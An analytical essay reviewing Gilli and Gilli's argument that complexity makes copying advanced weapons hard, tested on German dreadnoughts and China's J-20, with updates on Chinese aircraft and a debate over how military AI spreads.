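# Gilli and Gilli on the limits of military imitation, and the debate over China's AI catch-up

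## Why copying advanced weapons became harder: the argument step by step

States that fall behind in military technology have often tried to catch up by copying foreign weapons. They take a weapon apart to work out how to make it (reverse engineering), hire people who helped build it, or steal the drawings. If this works, the copier saves much of the time and money spent developing the original. American officials and scholars have worried for years that China is catching up with the United States in this way, with hacking as a main tool. That worry now extends to artificial intelligence (AI).

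In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, Winter 2018/19), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that the worry about rising powers copying advanced weapons is exaggerated. Modern weapons have become so complex, they claim, that a rising power can no longer catch up cheaply or quickly by copying them, even if it has the blueprints. They test the claim on Germany's imitation of British battleships before the First World War and on China's work on stealth fighters.

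### The view they oppose

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that a latecomer can grow faster by borrowing what the leaders have already worked out. Scholars of international relations applied the idea to weapons. Kenneth Waltz held that competition pushes states to imitate one another, and that the weapons of the major powers come to "look much the same all over the world". Robert Gilpin argued that a dominant state's military techniques have historically tended to spread to its rivals. P.W. Singer wrote that the first mover pays heavily, while the imitator can "free ride" on that spending and put its own money into improvements.

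Gilli and Gilli accept that copying advanced weapons once worked. In 1905 the Japanese navy still relied mostly on British-made warships. Japan bought foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and improved on them. By 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

Many writers think globalisation has made copying easier still. Commercial firms now drive much of the research that armed forces depend on, and countries can buy many advanced components on the world market. Michael Horowitz warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable". Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, feared that cyber espionage could cause "the greatest transfer of wealth in history".

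Gilli and Gilli reply that nobody had tested these claims. They also ask why any state would pay for innovation if it could wait and copy, but a lead of a few years may be worth the price. Their better evidence comes from research on business and the history of technology, where scholars have found that very advanced companies sometimes fail to reproduce an innovation even with full access to the original designs.

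### When copying pays

Copying gives an advantage only when it is cheaper and faster than inventing. For Gilli and Gilli, that requires two conditions:

- **Low entry barriers.** The copier can easily build or acquire the capabilities it needs to turn a foreign design into a working weapon.
- **Know-how that spreads.** The innovator's knowledge of how to design, develop and manufacture the weapon reaches the copier easily, and soon enough that the weapon is not obsolete by the time the copy is ready.

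To copy an advanced weapon, a country needs both know-how and suitable factories. A country with excellent factories but no know-how has to rediscover what the innovator learned, and one that steals the know-how can't use it without the right factories. Either way, it ends up paying a large part of what the innovator spent.

Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity has undermined both conditions since the second industrial revolution of 1870–1914. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s, and 300,000 by the 2010s. Software grew even faster. The F-4 Phantom II had 1,000 lines of code in 1958, the F-22 stealth fighter had 1.7 million in 2006, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015.

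As the number of parts increases, the number of possible conflicts between them rises much faster. A set of *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 parts make about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion, though most of those pairs never interact. This growth is quadratic, although Gilli and Gilli call it "exponential".

The parts have also become more sensitive. In a modern jet engine, a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of *The Diplomat*, Mauro Gilli explained that a flawless component may also corrode early because of the electrochemical potential between it and the part beside it. Inspecting the component alone would not reveal the problem. Gilli and Gilli argue that most of the difficulty lies in systems integration, the work of making many advanced components function together reliably.

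### Entry barriers: laboratories, factories and skills

A country needs absorptive capacity to use someone else's technology, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled people and accumulated knowledge that let it understand a foreign design and build it. Gilli and Gilli argue that copiers now need much more of this capacity, and that it has also become specific to weapons.

Before the Second World War, the list of requirements was short. Submarine builders needed reliable diesel engines, welding and an efficient design. Aircraft designers needed to understand aerodynamic structures and hydraulic controls. In the 1930s Germany, which had no significant aircraft industry, reached the forefront of aviation in about three years. After the war, the list grew to include avionics, materials science, atmospheric science and human physiology. The SR-71, a spy plane built by the American company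 Lockheed, flew at three times the speed of sound, and friction heated its body above 600°F. Lockheed had to develop special fuels, sealants, paints, wiring and manufacturing tools for that one aircraft. Fly-by-wire, in which computers carry out the pilot's commands, then added electronics and software engineering to the list.

A century ago a country could also draw on its civilian industry to make weapons. The skills and machine tools used for bicycles and sewing machines could also make cars, and in the First World War car makers moved into aircraft and tanks. Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Stealth aircraft require much greater precision. On the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, three screw heads protruding less than an eighth of an inch were enough to make it more visible to radar. Shipyard workers need six to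 eight years to approach full productivity, and the hardest jobs in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years' experience.

This is the article's main answer to the claim that dual-use technology helps latecomers. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan led the world in much of high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet the political scientist Stephen Brooks judged that Japan's F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on, and the F-2 cost at least twice as much to produce.

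### The Soviet propellers

Gilli and Gilli use submarine propellers to illustrate the problem. The US Navy had developed propellers that made its submarines much harder to hear. With help from John Walker's spy ring, the Soviet Union learned how the Americans made them. But cutting them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets could build, so the stolen information was of little use on its own.

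The Soviets then bought the machines. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, through a small trading company. From 1981 the Soviet organisation obtained four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls, and the deal included installation in Leningrad by specialists and a five-year service agreement. Four smaller machines followed. The sales broke the rules of COCOM, through which Western states coordinated export controls, and the sellers deceived their governments by describing the goods as less capable than they were.

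How much the Soviet navy gained is uncertain. King's College London reports an allegation that Soviet submarines became twenty times quieter in a very short time. Toshiba countered that the Soviets already had comparable French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The episode supports the claim that a copier needs more than drawings, but it is weaker support for the idea that the copier must develop the missing capacity at home. The Soviet Union could buy that capacity as a machine from a willing commercial firm, and the real barrier was an export rule that two companies evaded. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, noted that the Soviet Union had by then become less interested in stealing finished products than in acquiring the know-how to build them, which fits Gilli and Gilli's account of the bottleneck. But Wrubel also wrote that Western technology was saving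 the Soviets hundreds of millions of dollars and decades of development, a far larger benefit than Gilli and Gilli's theory would suggest.

### Know-how: from blueprints to teams

Early industrial know-how was fairly easy to write down. An engineer could often see how a machine worked by looking at it, and could learn much about how to make it. The Ford Motor Company let outsiders publish full accounts of its methods, and from the 1910s books and articles spread the principles of the assembly line to other industries.

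Much of the knowledge behind a modern weapon is tacit, meaning that people gain it by experience and cannot fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli give three reasons. First, designers and engineers face countless trade-offs and settle many of them by judgement. An employee with thirty years in manufacturing may recognise that one design will be easier to make than another but be unable to say exactly why. Second, teams learn by testing and tinkering, in an order that nobody would later choose to explain the result. Third, even complete blueprints omit details that the original engineers understood, such as the exact weight of a fastener or the chemistry of a rubber valve.

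Taking a weapon apart helps less than it used to, because its subsystems are now so tightly integrated and because software follows no physical law that an observer could infer from the hardware. Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen files may be out of date, contain instructions that seem to make no sense, or leave out how to produce certain materials. The resulting errors can be fatal even when tiny. His examples include impurities in a cast turbine blade and too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a new weld.

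In one of the article's examples, the United States struggled to reproduce its own technology, a classified material code-named "Fogbank" that is used in some American nuclear warheads. The United States stopped making it around 1989 and dismantled the plant, but later needed more to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. Gilli and Gilli write that the US Navy succeeded only after ten years and more than $90 million.

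*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, gives a somewhat different account. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was responsible for the work, and the Navy was its customer. NNSA identified Fogbank as a major risk in 2000 and completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The cost overrun was $69 million, of which only $22 million went on solving the production problems. Developing a substitute material cost $23 million, and keeping an assembly plant on standby cost $24 million. The higher figure may come from press accounts such as the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, which added the $23 million to the $69 million and so counted it twice.

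Auditors and officials also disagreed about the cause of the delay. The GAO found that NNSA had kept few records and that almost all the experienced staff had left, but it put most of the blame on management. The new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA made too little use of an existing pilot plant. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having lost the recipe but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made the job harder.

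The best evidence for tacit knowledge is a detail about Fogbank, a nuclear weapons material, that Gilli and Gilli do not use. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays a 2009 account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Engineers reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new plant made a purer material than the old one had. It did not work as intended because the warhead design depended on the impurity. The original makers may not have known this, in which case they could not have written it down. Fogbank is a poor measure of what copying costs, but it shows that a country with the records, the money and samples of the finished product can still fail to remake its own material at the first attempt.

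Know-how has also moved from individuals to organisations. This organisational knowledge is spread so widely across a team that no single member could pass it on. When Nikola Tesla emigrated, by contrast, his knowledge went with him. Even Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who led Lockheed's work on some of the most advanced aircraft of his time, believed that the F-117 would never fly because its shape was so inefficient aerodynamically. He was right about the shape, but flight-control software kept the aircraft flying by making constant tiny corrections. That software rested on more than twenty years of work by dozens of people in a field outside his own. Teams have also grown, from fifty engineers on the F-117 to more than 6,000 on the F-35. Gilli and Gilli conclude that an engineer who defects or is kidnapped can supply only a fraction of what a rival needs.

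The argument would weaken if computers could turn this experience back into written instructions. Gilli and Gilli doubt that design software can do this, and they say the same of machine learning in passing, though they wrote before today's AI models. They cite the F/A-18 fighter. Computer methods failed to predict a problem with the aircraft and did little to help solve it, so the manufacturer had to rely on extensive ground and flight tests. On 3D printing, Andrea Gilli conceded to Gady that putting technical details into standard digital form might make some components easier to reproduce. He did not expect it to yield whole engines or radars, and a copied American part might still cause trouble in a Chinese aircraft.

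### What the argument does not claim

Gilli and Gilli argue that China cannot catch up for a fraction of the money and time that the leader spent, though they do not say that it will fail. Mauro Gilli told Gady that imitation remains possible but is "way more difficult than it used to be". The most common objection they met came from political scientists, who argued that a sufficiently determined state will find a way. They answer that money and resolve cannot replace experience, which takes years to build.

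The theory applies to efforts to match the performance of the most advanced platforms, such as fighters and submarines, but a rival may not need to match them. Mauro Gilli accepted that weapons designed to defeat such platforms are often much cheaper, as an anti-ship missile is compared with an aircraft carrier. But he pointed out that China is also building carriers and fighters.

The theory also doesn't include a timetable for catching up. Andrea Gilli allowed that some countries might catch up with time and effort, and he warned that a leading country quickly loses its experience if it doesn't use it. A Chinese weapon that eventually equals an American one would therefore refute the argument only if copying took far less time and money than developing the original.

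## Testing the argument: German battleships and Chinese stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers that tried to match the most important weapon of their day. Imperial Germany copied HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship Britain commissioned in 1906. China has tried to copy the F-22, the stealth fighter that entered service in the United States in 2005.

Gilli and Gilli chose China because it should be an easy case for the scholars they disagree with. If open markets and hacking make copying easier, China ought to have caught up faster than Germany did. China's economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88% between 1890 and 1916. Chinese military spending rose about tenfold, to $228 billion, while German spending only doubled. Germany also had to pay for an army to face France and Russia, whereas China has faced no serious threat on land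 since the Soviet Union collapsed. Above all, China has had far more access to foreign technology through Western investment, joint ventures and espionage.

### Germany and HMS Dreadnought

*Dreadnought* made all earlier battleships obsolete, with the firepower of two or three of them. Germany seemed badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and by 1906 it had little more than a decade of experience building modern ones.

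The German navy also wasted time. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval build-up, resisted more capable ships because their cost might break up the political coalition that paid for the fleet. German shipyards had known about the British concept since 1903 but kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905. Tirpitz also obstructed German research on steam turbines, the new engines that gave *Dreadnought* its speed.

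Germany caught up anyway, within three to five years by Gilli and Gilli's count. By 1910–11, German companies without foreign partners were building modern turbines, some of them better than British ones. The steelmaker Krupp's 6-inch armour protected a ship about as well as 8-inch British plate. The navy had neglected fire control, the equipment for aiming guns at distant moving ships, so it bought a British rangefinder to compare with its own new design, and the two performed about equally well. Much of this progress came from industries in which Germany was already strong, such as steel and chemicals, which fits the claim that a country could once turn general industrial skill into weapons.

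At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British guns scored 117 hits, a rate of 2.45%, and German guns scored 83, a rate of 2.3%. Gilli and Gilli infer that the two sides had roughly equal technology. But hit rates also depend on visibility, range and training. German shooting got worse during the day while British shooting improved, which the brothers attribute to better British drill. The turbines and armour are stronger evidence of equal technology than the hit rates.

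### China and the F-22

China had help that Germany never had. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers gained access to about 50 terabytes of data on Pentagon servers, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. It had access to Rolls-Royce jet engines in the 1970s, received Israeli help with radar and avionics in the 1980s, later built Russian Su-27 fighters under licence, and recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace organisations.

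The J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior to the F-22. Its sides and rear were too visible to radar and heat sensors. It also had canards (small wings ahead of the main ones), which make an aircraft easier to detect from the front.

The engines were a bigger problem. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing an engine for its combat aircraft. The model intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later, according to an anonymous source, engineers still did not know the main reason for its problems. The J-20 therefore flew with weaker engines, at first Russian and then Chinese. Neither type allowed it to supercruise, or sustain supersonic flight without the afterburner, which uses a lot of fuel. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines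 again.

The evidence on software is thinner. Chinese media had reported faults in the J-20's flight-control software. Gilli and Gilli infer that China had probably not mastered the software for radar and for combining data from several sensors either, because it is harder to write. They acknowledge that little information is available.

China's older fighters support the argument better, because China had complete foreign aircraft to work from. The J-11 is its version of the Su-27. At one point its Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty hours, compared with every four hundred for the Su-27. The J-15 is a reverse-engineered copy of a Russian carrier fighter more than thirty years old. Its engines are so weak that, to take off from a carrier, it must carry only half its fuel or only four missiles.

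### How much did China save?

Gilli and Gilli estimate that copying made the J-20 just 14 to 20% cheaper than the F-22. But they cite an estimate of $100–120 million for a J-20 and a price of about $143 million for an F-22, which implies a saving of 16 to 30%. A saving of 30% would weaken their description of it as "hardly impressive".

Unit price is also a poor measure of what copying saves. An imitator mainly hopes to save on research and development, which the price of one aircraft may not include. Lower Chinese wages could reduce the price even if China had copied nothing. But the J-20 was the weaker aircraft, and Gilli and Gilli expected its cost to rise as China fixed its faults.

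The comparison of how long each country took is more convincing. The F-22 became operational about twenty years after its development began, and China, which started work on the J-20 in the late 1990s, also took about twenty years. But the brothers seem to count Germany's time from the appearance of the finished British ship and China's from the start of its own programme. If both counts start when the rival's weapon entered service, Germany took three to five years and China took twelve. That narrows the gap, but China still took more than twice as long, and its aircraft did not yet match the original.

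A more serious problem is that the two countries started from different positions. Germany in 1906 already had some of the world's best steel and chemical companies. China in the 1990s had experience building only Soviet combat aircraft designed in the 1950s and 1960s. China may have been slow because it started so far behind, not because stealth fighters are harder to copy than battleships.

Gilli and Gilli anticipate this objection and ask how a more advanced country would have done. They answer with the United States, which stopped producing the F-22 in 2011. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of procuring 194 aircraft. So even the country that developed the F-22, with every document and many of the original engineers, would have had to pay heavily to make it again.

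The example shows that production capacity disappears quickly, but it doesn't settle how hard copying is. Restarting a closed production line means paying for tools and suppliers as well as recovering lost know-how, and the estimate doesn't separate these costs. The United States also didn't try to restart the line. Japan's disappointing F-2 fighter is probably a better answer to the objection, since Japan already had advanced industry.

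### Critics and replies

In The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley wrote that the argument, if correct, challenges a basic assumption in theories of power transition, which concern what happens when a rising state overtakes a dominant one. Much writing on the United States and China assumes that the leader's technological advantage shrinks with time, but if Gilli and Gilli are right, the advantage of moving first may be growing.

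Farley also objected that although China was behind the United States in stealth, it was ahead of everyone else. The brothers replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that stealth had spread strikingly little. A Soviet physicist published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and American engineering professors have published technical insights since the 1980s. Yet thirty years after the first stealth aircraft entered service, no country except the United States had fielded a bomber like the B-2 or a fighter like the F-22. The brothers added that second place may be worth little, because even a tiny defect can reveal an aircraft to radar.

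This is a reasonable defence of the American lead, but it doesn't fully answer Farley. Russia had been building advanced fighters for decades and was China's main supplier. If experience matters as much as the brothers claim, Russia should have come second. China's money and access to foreign technology seem to have helped it overtake a more experienced country.

Jet engines are the easiest case for judging the objection that a determined state will find a way. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s and had invested more than $20 billion in the past decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in tests. He thought political scientists were generalising from Imperial Germany and the early Soviet Union, which succeeded when technology was simpler. By the 1970s, he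 said, the Soviet approach no longer worked. China has since equipped most J-20s with its own engines, so a determined state did eventually build a usable one, but it took more than thirty years.

Critics also ask why China would need to match American platforms. Gady pointed out that a long-range anti-ship missile costs between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, while the aircraft carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford* will cost more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli replied that the United States can also force its rivals to spend heavily, as its B-1 bomber forced the Soviet Union to do on air defence. He also argued that China's purchases of carriers and fighters mean it either doubts its missiles or is wasting money.

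That last argument leaves out a simpler explanation, which is that China wants missiles to keep American forces away from its coast and carriers to operate further from home. In *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower*, McCabe (2026), a retired US Air Force Reserve officer, puts China's conventional missile force at 900 short-range, 1,300 medium-range and 550 intermediate-range missiles, and judges that they cost less than the defences needed to stop them. This is consistent with the claim that fighters are hard to copy, but it means that a country can threaten American forces without copying their fighters.

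The article also drew a response in *International Security* itself, from Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh. Gilli and Gilli had disputed the views of Horowitz and other scholars on copying. They co-signed the eight-page exchange, *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

### Chinese combat aircraft in 2026

China now builds stealth fighters in large numbers. Janes' *Special Report* (2024) estimated that the air force was operating about 195 J-20s in mid-2024, after adding more than 70 in eleven months. McCabe says more than 320 had been built by early 2025, with production at 120 a year. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since even at that rate the fleet Janes counted would have grown only to about 275, but Janes counted aircraft in service and McCabe counts aircraft built. By either count, China has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s. Defence Blog's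 *China closes gap with U.S. in fifth-gen fighter race* puts the number of F-22s at about 180. The United States still has the larger stealth fleet when its F-35s are included.

China has made less progress with the engine designed for the J-20, the WS-15. An upgraded version of the fighter, the J-20A, flew at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai airshow on December 4, 2026. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick 2026) reports that the two aircraft seen so far still had engines from the older WS-10 series. These reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, while the target for the WS-15 is 40,000. A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023, but nobody outside China knows how many are in service. The new engine may still have problems, or China may have decided that the latest WS-10 is good enough.

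Chinese and American sources disagree about how good the aircraft are. Li (2026), in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A*, cites one Chinese military commentator who says that domestic engines already let the J-20 cruise at supersonic speed, and another who says that the aircraft marks China's move from following the leading air powers to leading them. Major Derek Ecklebe, a US Air Force officer at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, says in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) that unreliable engines limit how often the J-20 and the older J-10 can fly. He also says that China's newer J-35 reproduces features of the American F-35 but puts hardware ahead of adaptable software and updated tactics. Even McCabe, who is alarmed by China's build-up, notes that the J-20 carries few weapons and is not stealthy from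 all directions.

Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, and no J-20 has fought an F-22. The closest thing to combat evidence is Pakistan's 2025 clash with India, in which Chinese weapons apparently performed very well, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. But Pakistan doesn't fly the J-20, so the clash provides little evidence about Chinese stealth.

China is also working on several other aircraft:

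- The J-35, a smaller stealth fighter, is in production for the air force, the navy's carriers and export.
- Two tailless combat aircraft, unofficially called the J-36 and J-50, first appeared in late 2024. The J-36 was still in testing in September 2026, and its design was still changing, according to Trevithick (2026), in *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights*.
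- The GJ-11, a stealth drone, has carried out its first live-fire strike and has flown with J-16 and J-20 fighters, as Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, reported from Chinese footage.
- The H-20 stealth bomber had still not appeared in public when McCabe wrote in February 2026. The American B-2 first flew in 1989 and became operational in 1997.

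### A slow catch-up, but perhaps not an expensive one

The record since 2019 mostly supports the claim that copying is slow. Almost thirty years after China began work on the J-20, new production aircraft still fly without the engine designed for them. China has also learned in roughly the way Gilli and Gilli would expect. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* attributes China's progress to the valuable experience its engineers gained from a wide range of programmes since the 1990s, including copies and upgrades, so on this account the copies were useful mainly as training.

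The claim that catching up is expensive has weaker support. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (March 2026) puts Chinese military research at $20–50 billion a year, compared with about $140 billion in the United States. The Chinese figure is uncertain. The report describes it as 5 to 10% of defence spending, but that share of the announced $277 billion budget would be only $14–28 billion, so the estimates must be based on much higher real spending. China also develops jet engines through national programmes whose costs may not appear in the defence budget. Even so, if China is producing this range of weapons for well under half of what the United States spends on research, it may be saving more than Gilli and Gilli allowed.

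Researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology credit a system that brings universities, civilian institutes and private companies into weapons work. If they are right, civilian industry is more useful for making weapons than Gilli and Gilli believe. But they work for the Chinese military, and they describe how the system should cut costs without measuring how much it has saved.

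The brothers' forecast has held up less well than their theory. Andrea Gilli told Gady that globalisation and dual-use components would not take away the American defence industry's advantage any time soon. Seven years later, McCabe writes that unquestioned American military superiority over China is ending or has already ended. He attributes this not only to stealth aircraft but also to missiles, air defences, satellites and sheer numbers, so a rival can erode American superiority even if copying a fighter remains slow.

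The J-35 may be the best available test of the theory, because it resembles the F-35, an American aircraft that China has studied closely. If it matched the F-35 with much less development time and money, that would count strongly against Gilli and Gilli. The comparison would have to cover engine life, sensors and software as well as shape, and outsiders can't yet see most of these. It would also count strongly against the theory if a company with little experience of combat aircraft built a first-rate fighter mainly from stolen files.

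Late success by an experienced Chinese manufacturer would prove much less. Gilli and Gilli could attribute it to learning by doing, and their critics could attribute it to the state's determination. The J-36 and J-50 don't help settle the argument either, because the United States has no tailless fighter in service for China to copy. If China fields them first and they work well, the American lead in combat aircraft will be in doubt for reasons that have little to do with imitation.

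## Fielding AI in armed forces: does the argument hold?

AI is mostly software, unlike battleships and stealth fighters, which a country has to build. Commercial companies develop much of it, and anyone who obtains a finished program can copy it. Gilli and Gilli wrote only briefly about AI in their article but have returned to it since, and other scholars have asked whether it will spread faster than earlier weapons did.

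### What Gilli and Gilli say about AI

In their article, Gilli and Gilli argue that AI can complement human creativity and intuition in weapons design but cannot replace them. They also expect armed forces to find AI hard to exploit, because building it into weapons requires heavy investment in many disciplines and a lot of trial and error. A company that makes an aircraft more autonomous, for example, needs psychologists and specialists in human-computer interaction as well as engineers. More autonomy also requires more software and hardware, which adds to the complexity that makes weapons hard to copy. They therefore expect imitation to keep getting harder, but they limit this forecast to "the current technological paradigm" and leave open whether new technologies will change how countries make things.

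The claim that AI only complements human creativity no longer holds, at least in mathematics, where AI models were producing original proofs by late 2026. This weakens the argument about weapons less than it might seem to, because a computer can check a whole proof, but someone has to build a new jet engine and run it to establish that it will last. The argument would be weaker if AI greatly reduced the number of prototypes that fail.

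In *Preparing for "NATO-mation"*, a February 2019 policy brief for the NATO Defense College, Andrea Gilli answered two common fears about AI and the military balance: that AI would let any country catch up with its rivals, and that it would let one country pull ahead. He argued that these fears contradict each other. If armed forces can easily turn commercial AI into fighting power, rivals will soon match or counter any advance, so nobody gains a lasting advantage. If they can't do so easily, they will need years of investment and practice, and nobody will catch up quickly.

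Gilli thought the slow outcome more likely. In the mid-nineteenth century the French navy tried to offset British superiority with steam engines, iron hulls and explosive shells. The engines had limited endurance, the hulls could not stay afloat when hit, and the shells had a shorter range than solid shot. These technologies took almost a century to transform naval warfare. He also pointed out that a cheap new technology increases demand for whatever people use with it. Drones made video surveillance much easier, so armed forces suddenly needed more bandwidth and more analysts to study the images.

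The brothers made a similar argument together that December. In *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argued that disruption had become more demanding, especially for ships and aircraft that have to operate against capable opponents. They were responding to some analysts' belief that AI, quantum computing and 3D printing would offer cheap options to countries without an established defence industry. In August they had presented a paper on the wider subject, "Military Power in the Second Machine Age", at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

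### Does the dilemma work?

Andrea Gilli's dilemma is a good answer to the fear that one country will use AI to gain permanent superiority, but it is much less comforting for a country that is already ahead. If AI spreads easily, the leader loses some of its lead, which is what worries American officials.

A temporary advantage can also be enough to win a war. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of France in 1940. Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out a new way to use them together. The Allies could have copied it eventually, but France fell within weeks.

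More seriously, the dilemma treats AI as a single thing that spreads either easily or slowly. To use AI in war, an armed force needs a model, computers, data, secure communications, trained people and a plan for using them all. It might download the model for free and still need ten years to acquire the rest. Then a country with better data and better-trained people could keep its advantage for a long time, even if every rival had the same software. Gilli's own point about bandwidth and analysts suggests the same.

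### When AI spreads quickly, and when it does not

Horowitz disagrees with Gilli and Gilli about copying weapons, but his view of AI is closer to theirs. He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. He describes two scenarios for AI.

In one scenario, military AI grows out of commercial AI. Companies sell their technology abroad, competitors imitate it, and researchers publish their code, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. The first country to adopt an application then keeps its lead only briefly, and the military gap between the United States and China narrows, as do gaps among other countries. If everyone has software of similar quality, armed forces may compete on numbers instead, for example with large swarms of cheap drones.

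In the other scenario, moving first brings a larger and longer-lasting advantage. Horowitz expects this if the most important military uses of AI have no close civilian equivalent. Software that coordinates a whole battle might be one such use. Image recognition has civilian uses, but a military version needs extra protection against hacking, jamming and deception. High computing costs would also slow the spread of AI, although a trained model needs far less computing power to run than it took to train.

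Horowitz suggests that systems integration may deter many armed forces from investing in AI. He cites Gilli and Gilli's article, then forthcoming under an earlier title, and says in a note that he is extending their argument.

Horowitz calls stealth an outlier that has been harder to copy than any other military technology of the past few hundred years. If he is right, Gilli and Gilli's main modern case makes copying look harder than it usually is. Their evidence on jet engines and submarine propellers suggests that stealth is not a complete exception, but engines and propellers, like stealth aircraft, are physical objects that require extremely precise manufacturing. None of these cases shows that software is equally hard to copy.

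Horowitz is also less confident that the leading power will use its technology well. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was so attached to battleships that it first saw carriers as a source of planes to spot for the battleships. The United States and Japan realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. Horowitz saw a possible modern parallel in the US Navy's decision to buy a refuelling drone instead of developing an armed, stealthy one. On this view, the United States could keep its lead in AI technology and still lose its military advantage.

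### Why electricity did not help every army equally

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that a commercial technology does not necessarily narrow the gap between armed forces. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, which keeps improving, has a wide range of uses, and brings its full benefits only after people change much else around it. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and made large gains only after they reorganised so that each machine had its own motor. Similarly, the US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

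Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military promoted electrification by sponsoring research, training scientists and buying more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. It excelled in one area, electric mines, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn about them. But Russia had few skilled electrical workers and no leading electrical company of its own, so it depended on imports for critical parts.

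Russia's weakness in military communications showed at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914. One of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones, and the Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, became very good at intercepting and disrupting enemy communications.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a broad civilian base of engineers, companies and infrastructure. A few brilliant specialists or an early breakthrough are not enough. To test whether Russia lagged behind Britain simply because it was poorer, they also look at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills, and find that the Russian navy came much closer to the British. This makes their explanation more convincing, but it is still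 a single historical case. Software can spread much faster than generators and cables, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that the lessons may not carry over to AI.

Ding and Dafoe cite Gilli and Gilli as an example of research on technological complexity, and agree with them that acquiring a technology is very different from being able to use it. But they disagree about civilian industry. Gilli and Gilli think it can contribute little to advanced weapons, while Ding and Dafoe's theory implies that, for AI, civilian companies are the main source of military strength.

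China has a large technology industry and many software engineers. If Ding and Dafoe are right, these should help the Chinese armed forces much more with AI than they did with stealth. Ding has since judged that the United States is still better placed, because its AI specialists work across more of the economy. This reason to expect an American advantage differs from the one Gilli and Gilli emphasise, which is experience in making weapons.

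### Why war is a hard place to use AI

Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI relies on plentiful data, frequent opportunities for training, and companies that obey the law. War offers much less of all three, because information is confused, enemies try to deceive each other, and major wars are rare. Lindsay therefore thinks commercial success may be a poor guide to how AI will perform in combat. He expects armed forces to use AI mostly in more orderly settings, and to create more procedures and bureaucracy to make it work.

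Jon Lindsay doesn't rely on Gilli and Gilli when he introduces this argument, although they thank him for comments on their article. He starts from the economics of AI, while they start from the engineering of weapons. Both approaches suggest that AI will be hard to use in battle, but only Gilli and Gilli's implies a clear advantage for the leading country, since the problems Lindsay describes would affect the United States as well as China.

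They might not affect both equally, however. American forces have fought repeatedly in recent decades, while China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. The United States therefore has more combat experience to draw on, but most of it comes from fighting much weaker opponents and may be of limited use in preparing for a war with China.

### What China's purchases show

Chinese strategists describe military modernisation in three parts. Mechanisation gives the armed forces modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatisation links them through digital networks. "Intelligentisation" adds AI to automate operations and help commanders make decisions. China has made significant progress on the first two.

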